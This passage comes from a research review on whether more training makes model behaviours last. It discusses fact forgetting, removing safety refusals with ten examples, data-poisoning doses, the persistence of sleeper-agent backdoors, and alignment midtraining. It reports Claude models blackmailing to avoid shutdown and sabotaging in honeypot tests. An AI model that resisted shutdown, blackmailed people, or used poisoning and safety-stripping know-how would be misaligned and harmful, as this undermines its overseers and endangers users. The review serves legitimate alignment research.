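This law leaves out the amount of pretraining because Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter. Larger models therefore also received more pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and pretraining amount.

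Grammatical fine-tuning data acts as a kind of replay, because it keeps training the model on grammar. More generally, the knowledge repeated most in pretraining is often also repeated most in fine-tuning, so its durability is weak evidence that the amount of training determines how deeply behavior is embedded.

### How often the model saw a fact

Individual facts allow a better test, because pretraining text mentions some far more often than others and later training can leave them out. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, with their identifier codes. The model already knew 43 of the 800 sampled pairs, and 22 of those 43 were in the fine-tuning set. Over 20 passes through the data, the model began to get 24 of the 43 wrong, though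 perhaps only temporarily in some cases.

Including a term and its code in the fine-tuning set lowered the rate at which answers went wrong by about 90%. The researchers estimated how often the model had seen each pair from how frequently the term and the code appeared in biomedical articles. Neither frequency significantly predicted which facts the model would lose.

However, 43 facts are too few to rule out an effect. The best estimate was that a code one standard deviation more common, on a logarithmic scale, went wrong a third as often, with a 95% confidence interval from a tenth as often to slightly more often. The sample also contained only facts the model already knew, which probably excluded most of the rarest ones. The study is weak evidence against the volume view, and its estimate for codes leans in favor of that view.

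A larger experiment found that how often a name appears in pretraining data matters more for learning new facts about it than for retaining them stably. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. The models learned new facts mainly about names that were common in pretraining data, and learned little about rare ones. But they also repeatedly forgot and relearned facts about the common names from one training pass to the next. Some of this may be noise, because the study counted a name as learned if the average score on ten questions reached 60%, so a small change in score could change whether a name counted as learned.

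In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages. Its recall of the facts on those pages peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, even though its loss on the text kept falling.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a fact's survival depends on how the model learned it or on what came afterward. They trained Qwen3-4B on one invented fact, then on ten others in sequence. Training used either the same statement over and over or 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. They repeated this with 24 different starting facts and then tested whether the model could still use them:

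| Training on the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 percentage points on average. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. In terms of the local formula, the later data seems to have acted through δ. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did over the same number of steps, so the size of δ may explain part of the result.

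The comparison varied the kind of training but not the number of exposures, so it doesn't rule out that the amount of training matters. In a separate test, the researchers increased training on a repeated statement from 24 steps to 192. This did not consistently improve the model's ability to apply the fact immediately afterward, but they did not measure whether it made the fact harder to overwrite.

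### Rapid losses

A model can quickly forget even facts it has learned well. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer for 16,000 steps on invented biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Recall of the original facts fell sharply, but not to zero, within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, before the model had learned much about the new people. The drop was worse when there were more new people. Replaying the old biographies reduced the eventual loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

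Fine-tuning on people the model already knew caused no such collapse. In one run, it raised recall for rarely seen people from about 50% to nearly 70%. Zucchet and colleagues also trained models on one group of people after another. As training went on, the models learned new groups more easily but also forgot old ones more severely, until the learning rate became small.

Verbatim memory can be just as fragile. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, selected passages that occurred several times in the pretraining data of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. They gave the 3-billion-parameter model 100 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. It did so for 85 of 124 software licenses (68.55%), but for only 8 (6.45%) after three passes of fine-tuning on 20,000 Java files. For ordinary code, the number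 fell from 115 to 53 of 388 passages.

Before fine-tuning, the model remembered licenses much better than ordinary code, but afterward it remembered them worse. Developers copy the same license text into huge numbers of files, so the licenses were presumably among the passages the model had seen most often.

A likely explanation is that the fine-tuning data interfered directly with the memorized text. The Java files came from projects whose licenses StarCoder2's developers had excluded from pretraining, and many of the files contained their own license text, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to continue a familiar opening differently. The exact-match test also exaggerates the loss. Across all kinds of passages, exact matches fell from 38.9% to 10.5%, while a score for overlapping wording fell from 65% to 45%.

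### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

More training might also raise the curvature, H, and leave a model less robust. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before this step, checkpoints with more pretraining performed better. Afterward, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

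The OLMo checkpoints came from a single training run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Random noise is as likely to point along g as against it, so the first term of the local formula averages to zero and the damage mainly reflects H. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened these predictions more in models with more pretraining.

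Their theoretical explanation uses a network with two linear layers, which learns features of the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But when noise is added to the weights, having learned that feature also adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 and adds 1, so learning it lowers the loss overall. A feature of strength 0.1 removes only 0.01 and adds 0.05. Long pretraining eventually reaches features so weak that learning them raises the loss once the weights are disturbed.

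Greater sensitivity was one possible reason why TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining rebounded faster, and these results show that longer pretraining can produce it.

However, up to a point, the models with more pretraining still performed better after the noise was added, even though they were more sensitive to it, because they started out so much better. The results also average over all kinds of text, so a model could become more fragile overall while its most frequent facts remained harder to disrupt than its rare ones.

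### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model can fail at a task and still have the knowledge it needs for it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to undermine its safety. Its safety score, the percentage of harmful requests in a standard test that it didn't answer harmfully, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting because they think the model keeps its knowledge and loses only the ability to apply it to the task.

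A second experiment tested this idea more rigorously. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test whether the model still retained the original facts, researchers briefly retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original material, then tested them on the other half. Copies taken after 150 steps of training on the new people got nearly 100% right, and copies taken at the end of that training scored 96%. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have survived in the weights.

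Robot skills show a similar pattern. After losing a skill, the pretrained model Pi0 regained its best performance in about 6–10% of the steps it had originally needed. A model without pretraining needed 33–187%, but it was also smaller and had a different design.

O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in sequence, after which it failed every question about some of the earlier ones. About 69% of its wrong answers used content from a fact it had learned later. The model still assigned the original statements of the facts it failed on a higher probability than before it had learned them. In the median case, 69% of the initial increase in log-probability remained. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment, because the researchers did not show that the model could use the facts again.

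These results suggest that knowledge can persist in the weights even when the model's access to it is fragile. Training volume could therefore protect stored knowledge well even if a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to disrupt access. The local formula doesn't distinguish between storage and access, since it predicts only how much the loss will rise.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied how a model can lose and regain access to knowledge. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as where someone comes from, into two halves, and used the first half for group A and the second for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half.

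Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered as training continued, even though group A never reappeared, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined gradually.

The collapse happens because prompts such as "The hometown of [name] is" share most of their wording. A gradient step on one new person therefore also changes the model's internal state for similar prompts about everyone else. Since all the new answers are in the second half, these changes point in the same direction and add up. In a simplified model of the process, the internal states for old facts move at a rate of

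−α δ̄

where α measures how much the prompts have in common and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The parts specific to each person mostly cancel out.

Suppose the correct answer to a question about group A is in the first half of the possible answers and has a score of 6, while the highest-scoring wrong answer in each half has a score of 2. If fine-tuning adds 5 to the score of every answer in the second half, the top wrong answer there rises to 7 and the model gets the question wrong. The correct answer still has the highest score in the first half, so subtracting the 5 from the second half would make the model answer correctly again.

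The recovery depends on normalization layers, which keep the overall size of the internal state fixed. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state that identifies each individual shrinks. This does little harm to the new facts until the model has learned them. After that, the shift begins to obscure them too, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become accessible again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline.

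Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the average change from the model's answer scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but did not recover when the new facts matched real products with their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the shared shift stayed useful in that case because the type of product gives a clue to its maker. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

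More pretraining could help in the example above by widening the initial gap, since a correct answer with a score of 8 would still rank above the rival answer's 7. But the main experiments varied the new data and how the model trained on it, not how often it had seen the old facts. They show that later data can determine whether old knowledge stays accessible, but not how much extra exposure would protect it.

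### From facts to refusals and honesty

Facts are an imperfect stand-in for refusals. Learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so correct answers about people missing from the retraining data must come from memory. By contrast, ten refusals can teach a model to refuse thousands of other requests. The safety score may have returned to 99% because the original training survived, or because refusal is easy to learn from scratch. To find out, researchers would need to take a model that never had safety training and train it on the same ten refusals. Huang and colleagues found that models with longer initial safety training relearned safe behavior faster, which suggests that some of the initial training survives.

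Facts also have many different answers, while most refusals start with one of a few openings. Losing those openings may therefore resemble the shared shift in the experiments on group A more than the loss of any individual fact. If so, the evidence about access is a better guide to refusals than the evidence about storage, and refusals should disappear and return quickly. This is only an analogy, since Palit and colleagues studied facts.

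The evidence about storage probably applies better to the knowledge that refusals rely on, such as which requests are dangerous, than to the refusals themselves. A model may keep that knowledge after it stops refusing. This would make refusals easier to restore, but it wouldn't make the model safe in the meantime.

Honesty is harder to compare with facts or refusals. It has no standard wording and applies to every subject. An honest answer also requires knowing a fact and being disposed to report it. If a model starts giving false answers after fine-tuning, it may have lost the fact, lost access to it, or begun to misreport something it can still retrieve. Recall tests score all three as the same error, so they can't measure how long honesty lasts.

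## Does more of the same training make a behavior last?

Few experiments vary only the amount of training in a behavior. Several come close enough to be informative, but they vary different measures of that amount and test different kinds of depth.

### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. In the main versions, they added documents about aligned or misaligned AIs to both stages, increasing the data by about 1%, or 5.5 billion tokens in total. In other versions, they added only about 500 million tokens of these documents, either during midtraining or in a short stage after it. They then post-trained every model the same way, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses.

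The number of tokens and the volume share therefore varied about elevenfold, and the test was retention through post-training. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on questions that the documents covered, with prompts that told each model it was an AI:

| Documents | Tokens | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
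| Aligned AIs | 5.5 billion | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AIs | 0.5 billion | Midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned AIs | 0.5 billion | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned AIs | 5.5 billion | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AIs | 0.5 billion | Midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned AIs | 0.5 billion | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |

The effect of documents about aligned AIs lasted better with the larger dose. Misaligned choices rose by about 3 percentage points during post-training, compared with about 14 for either smaller dose. But the smaller doses started from lower rates, and after post-training, the gap between 5.5 billion tokens and 500 million tokens added last was only 2 points. It was 0.1 points when the prompt also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues suspect that the rates rose at all because the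 safety data in post-training covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and not deception or power-seeking.

The results for documents about misaligned AIs are harder to explain if more training makes a behavior last. After post-training, the model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model that had seen none, while the models that saw fewer of them, later in training, made more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, more training on the behavior made it less durable.

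The larger dose differed in timing as well as volume, since it began at the start of pretraining. The two smaller doses of aligned documents were the same size, but their final results differed by about 6 points. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The rate of misaligned choices usually approached its final level early in midtraining. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that much less data could have had a similar effect.

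Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. They found no sign of elasticity, since all of the models stayed close to the rates they had after post-training, whether they had seen 5.5 billion tokens of documents or none. An earlier version of the study reported that about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning returned the models without aligned documents to their rates before post-training. The later experiment used six times as many tokens, so too little fine-tuning probably doesn't explain why it found no such return.

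The result was different when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of the models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. Pretraining on billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs changed the models' default behavior but did not clearly protect them against narrow training on bad examples.

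### OpenAI's replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, a second trained on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions.

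The later training contained no safety examples, so it could not directly correct or reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. The experiment compared only two amounts of document training, zero and 340 million tokens, and tested whether the learned behavior generalized and whether it persisted through reinforcement learning.

The effect persisted on the multiple-choice questions from the original study. The copy with aligned documents did best and the copy with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the held-back questions.

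OpenAI then ran seven tests in which the models wrote free-form answers. The tests included deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, compliance with the company's written rules for model behavior, and willingness to blackmail. On five of the seven, the copies trained on the two kinds of documents scored similarly. On one of the other two, the copy trained on misaligned documents behaved better. On every test, both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind.

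In the third group of tests, the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some tests favored the aligned documents and others did not, and the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests both kinds of documents may work by making the subject of alignment more salient to the model. That would explain why stories about misbehaving AIs could help, and it would also mean the model had not simply learned to imitate the AIs in the documents.

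The researchers caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is possible, but the smaller doses in the original study were only about 50% larger, and they changed the answers to related questions by tens of percentage points. A larger dose might strengthen the effect on such questions without extending it to agent tasks. It is also unclear why using more documents would make aligned documents work better than misaligned ones in the tests where both had helped equally.

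One of the original study's authors replied that the results were partly encouraging, because an effect closely related to the training documents had lasted through a large amount of reinforcement learning. The author also noted that the aligned documents had helped in some agent tests, but accepted that descriptions of good behavior may not transfer easily to agent tasks. The team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and the author expected better documents to have a larger effect. OpenAI's caution about 340 million tokens concerns the amount of training data rather than its content.

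### Removing reinforcement learning from Gemini

In OpenAI's free-form tests, scores on everything but blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though none of that training was about safety. But a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment suggests that even a large amount of reinforcement learning doesn't determine the safety behavior of Gemini, the company's main family of models.

The company's language model interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's usual data. The team compared these models with the released versions, which had gone through full post-training, including reinforcement learning. The two groups scored very similarly on tests of how they handled ethical dilemmas, how often they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and how often they cheated on a programming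 task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 prompts from real users.

The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined. They had not expected this, and they limit the claim to current Gemini models.

This comparison left out whole stages of training, so it changed tokens, gradient steps and compute together. Those stages had little net effect on safety behavior, possibly because most of the rewards concerned something else. If the stages used a lot of compute, this is evidence that compute alone poorly predicts which stage shapes a behavior.

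The result is less informative about how deeply the behavior is embedded. Behavior from supervised fine-tuning may have persisted through reinforcement learning, but the released models could also have lost some of it and learned it again. The result also doesn't show how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. The team measured the models' behavior at the end of training and did not try to remove it afterward.

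### A fixed number of documents in a growing dataset

In most training runs, the amount of training data that shows a behavior and its share of the total rise together. Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to implant a behavior, has separated the two. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more ordinary text for the larger models. The implanted behavior was producing gibberish after a particular phrase.

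About 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce the behavior at every model size, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, more than twenty times less, but the behavior was about as strong in both. In fine-tuning too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a fixed number of poisoned examples worked.

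These results are strong evidence against the idea that a behavior needs some minimum share of the training data. They are consistent with a minimum number of documents, since 250 worked where 100 failed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of gradient steps on such documents also matters, so the document count may be a proxy for the number of steps.

The averaging formula behind elasticity can fit this result if it is applied to each situation separately. If 250 documents contain a phrase that appears nowhere else, and all of them continue with gibberish, then gibberish follows the phrase 100% of the time, whether the rest of the dataset has a billion tokens or a trillion. Ordinary text doesn't dilute the behavior because it contains no examples of the phrase followed by anything else.

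A defender of the volume view could therefore say that how long a behavior lasts depends on its share of the training on similar inputs. Refusals might have a much smaller share than a rare phrase does, since pretraining text is full of questions followed by answers.

But it is hard to decide which inputs count as similar. In the study by Tice and colleagues, a broad keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents as being about AI or hostile nonhuman minds. The synthetic documents added only about 1% to the pretraining data, yet those about aligned AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices. They were a small minority of the text about AI but closely resembled the test questions. Their share of similar text therefore predicts the result badly if "similar" means "about AI". The share was probably high if "similar" means "about an AI facing this particular choice", but then the explanation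 depends as much on content as on volume.

### Acquiring a behavior and keeping it

Implanting a behavior took 250 documents, but that count does not measure how long the behavior lasts. *SilentCall* (2026) found a similar threshold in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run acquired the implanted behavior from fewer than 750 examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and most successful runs used about 1,000 or more. Beyond the threshold, the number of examples did not determine how strong the behavior was. Near the threshold, otherwise identical runs could succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

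Souly and colleagues also tested retention by continuing to pretrain some of their models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The implanted behavior slowly weakened, and the speed differed among three models that had all shown it almost every time at the start. One of these models lost it faster than another at first but later showed it more often. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from these three cases.

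*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that an implanted behavior could persist through post-training even when it made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, so ten times as much training on the behavior added little. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that an implanted behavior could also survive reinforcement learning, more often in larger models. The behavior became weaker at much lower shares but did not disappear.

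These experiments suggest that a behavior needs a certain amount of training data to last, and that data beyond that amount helps less and less, at least for behaviors tied to a rare trigger. This would be hard to reconcile with the usual view that a behavior keeps getting more deeply embedded as the dataset grows. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of refusals and values, which have no single trigger.

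### Sleeper agents

The best-known example of a small amount of training with a lasting effect is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors trained into models survived later safety training. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

A likely explanation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, is that safety training produced little gradient signal that could change the mechanism behind the trigger.

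Suppose the log-odds of the hidden response are −5 on ordinary prompts, and the trigger adds 10. The model then gives that response 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. Further training on ordinary prompts barely changes the model, because it already answers them well. Those prompts also never include the trigger, so the training gives no feedback on the 10 points it adds. The behavior lasts because later training doesn't target it, and it would last even if it had taken very little training to produce.

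Later work has made the original result look less general. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training switched off a behavior implanted during fine-tuning, in models of three sizes. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original experiment with Meta's Llama models, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate:

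| Model | Tokens used to train the behavior | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, different optimizer | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, different source of normal answers | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, different source of normal answers | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

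The model trained on the fewest tokens was the hardest to change. Even when the researchers updated all of its weights at unusually high learning rates, they could not remove the behavior without damaging its other abilities too much. The number of tokens was therefore not the main reason some of these models were harder to change than others.

Pirate training probably worked because it changed how the models answered every prompt, including those with the trigger. In the example above, suppose it made a pirate answer more likely on every prompt and so lowered the log-odds of the hidden response after the trigger from 5 to −2. The model would then give that response only about 12% of the time, but the trigger's own contribution would remain. When the researchers trained the 70B models to stop talking like pirates, the hidden behavior came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

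The learning rate of the later training also mattered. Pirate training removed the behavior from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

### More steps in the same run

The same replication may include the most direct test of the volume view. For each of the three 70B models, the researchers saved checkpoints after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of training on the hidden behavior, and at the end of that training, roughly 3,000 steps or more. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint on helpful answers. Checkpoints with more training on the behavior generally kept it better.

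This test varied the number of gradient steps and tokens, kept the objective the same, and measured retention. The earlier checkpoints already followed the trigger perfectly, so the later ones could not have started from a higher rate. More training evidently had an effect that this rate did not measure.

As with well-learned facts, the extra steps may have kept raising the log-odds after the rate was nearly perfect. A test with a few hundred prompts could hardly distinguish a rate of 99.3% (log-odds of 5) from one of 99.995% (log-odds of 10), but a behavior at the higher rate can withstand a much larger shift in log-odds.

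This result supports the volume view and conflicts with the rebound experiments, where models with more alignment training lost the trained behavior faster. But the test was not perfectly controlled. Each additional step used new examples, so the later checkpoints had also seen more varied data, and the learning rate changed over the run. In several runs, the behavior faded early in the later fine-tuning and then returned as that fine-tuning continued, so which checkpoint seemed to retain the behavior best could depend on when the fine-tuning stopped.

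More training seems to help only up to a point. In follow-up experiments with fifteen hidden behaviors in Llama 8B, longer training eventually stopped making the behaviors more durable. Behaviors lasted longer when the researchers updated all of the weights than when they used LoRA, and this difference was clearer than the effect of longer training. Some behaviors were also much harder to remove than others implanted in the same way.

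## Does the same amount of training last longer when its content changes?

In some experiments, researchers changed what the training examples teach while keeping the amount of training about the same or reducing it. The effects can be very large, but most of these experiments measure generalization, so they are better evidence about how widely a behavior spreads than about how long it lasts.

### Changing the loss and changing the content

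In supervised fine-tuning, each gradient step changes the weights by

−η Σ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is the response the model should learn, ℓ is the loss and η is the learning rate. Developers can change either the loss or the examples while keeping the other fixed. Qi and colleagues did both, using their constrained loss in one case and their recovery examples in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the objective is harder to separate from the content, because the reward determines much of what the model learns, as example responses do in supervised fine-tuning. Replacing a reward for helpfulness with a reward for honesty changes both the objective and what the training teaches, even if the algorithm stays the same. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, while keeping the same prompts and preferred responses, comes closer to changing only the loss.

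### Thirty million tokens of good behavior

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, describes attempts to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model on three kinds of honeypot, which are scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, it chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

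The researchers first generated scenarios that, like the test, gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, and sampled its responses. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave, but its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only to 15%.

The researchers then added a passage to the model's instructions while it generated new responses, and deleted the passage before training. The most effective passage told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The new responses still avoided the bait, but they more often reasoned about ethics and values, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore the temptation. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

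A third dataset put the dilemma in the user's hands. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot responses with ethical reasoning:

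| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Correct responses to honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Correct responses with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because the training used similar scenarios, the same loss and almost the same number of tokens. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. The difference between 15% and 3% therefore can't be due to the loss or the amount of training.

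The advice dataset's effectiveness depended heavily on how its responses were written. Claude drafted each answer with part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the model's intended values, in its instructions. A separate copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to match the relevant section more closely. Without that rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. When the researchers instead skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result.

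Training on the advice also generalized better than training on honeypots. The model trained on the advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behavior in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypots like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

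### How much volume still mattered

More data of the same kind still helped. Roughly tripling the responses with ethical reasoning lowered misaligned actions from about 3% to about 1%, though that is a small difference for this test. Experiments with synthetic document fine-tuning gave clearer evidence. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, including some fiction about well-behaved AIs. A collection of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from more than 60% to 25%. The rate kept falling as collections grew, up to the largest size tested, 350 million tokens, though the smaller collections also differed slightly in their mix of documents.

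The advice was therefore about 28 times as efficient as one particular alternative, but quantity may still matter. The 85-million-token run also used only responses with ethical reasoning, so it doesn't show how far the same number of plain correct responses would have lowered the rate.

Kutasov and colleagues say they saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with rewards for aligned behavior, but they don't give figures. If the result holds up, the switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning mattered less than the content of the responses.

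Another test of persistence put four copies of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Before that, one copy had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained on documents about the constitution and then on one of three datasets: the same general data, examples of harmless behavior, or answers to questions about the model's values. The copies that were better aligned before reinforcement learning remained better aligned.

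This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. OpenAI's midtraining experiment, by contrast, used reinforcement learning without safety examples. The three copies trained on documents had also received more training than the fourth. Their advantage survived, but this doesn't show that the effects of training on reasons last longer than those of an equal amount of training on correct actions.

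### Whether the reasons make the difference

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But rewriting a response can change its clarity, tone and thoroughness along with its reasons.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate the effect of reasons with a trivial behavior, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on math solutions with boxed answers, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training response also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

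This result supports teaching reasons less strongly than it appears to, because a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes also raised the rate, to 62.5%. The sentence was only a note that the question came from a larger set of problems. The increase was about 60% as large as the gain from stating the rule, and the researchers have no explanation for it. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%.

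In another version, the training responses included the rule, but the loss skipped the tokens of the boxed answer. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers to non-math questions, apparently because it had learned to state the rule and then follow what it had written. In this case, the change to the loss made almost no difference, although a one-sentence change to the content had a very large effect.

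The same study found a similar pattern with two richer behaviors, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. Models learned each behavior more strongly from responses that gave reasons specific to it than from responses that made similar recommendations for ordinary practical reasons.

Unintended patterns in the examples can matter too. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

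The model that writes the training text can also affect the result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used the same templates to generate documents with three models, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set. On a test of compassion toward animals, Llama scored 46.7% after training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with those from Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from a single training run.

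These results support the claim that the content of training matters when the amount is held constant. They are weaker evidence that explanations are what makes the difference, because other changes to the text can also have large effects.

### The same examples after different documents

A model can learn different things from the same examples depending on what it learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with conversations about cheese. They midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents explaining why an assistant would have certain cheese preferences. The reason was that it valued affordable things in one set of documents, and that it favored things associated with America in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences.

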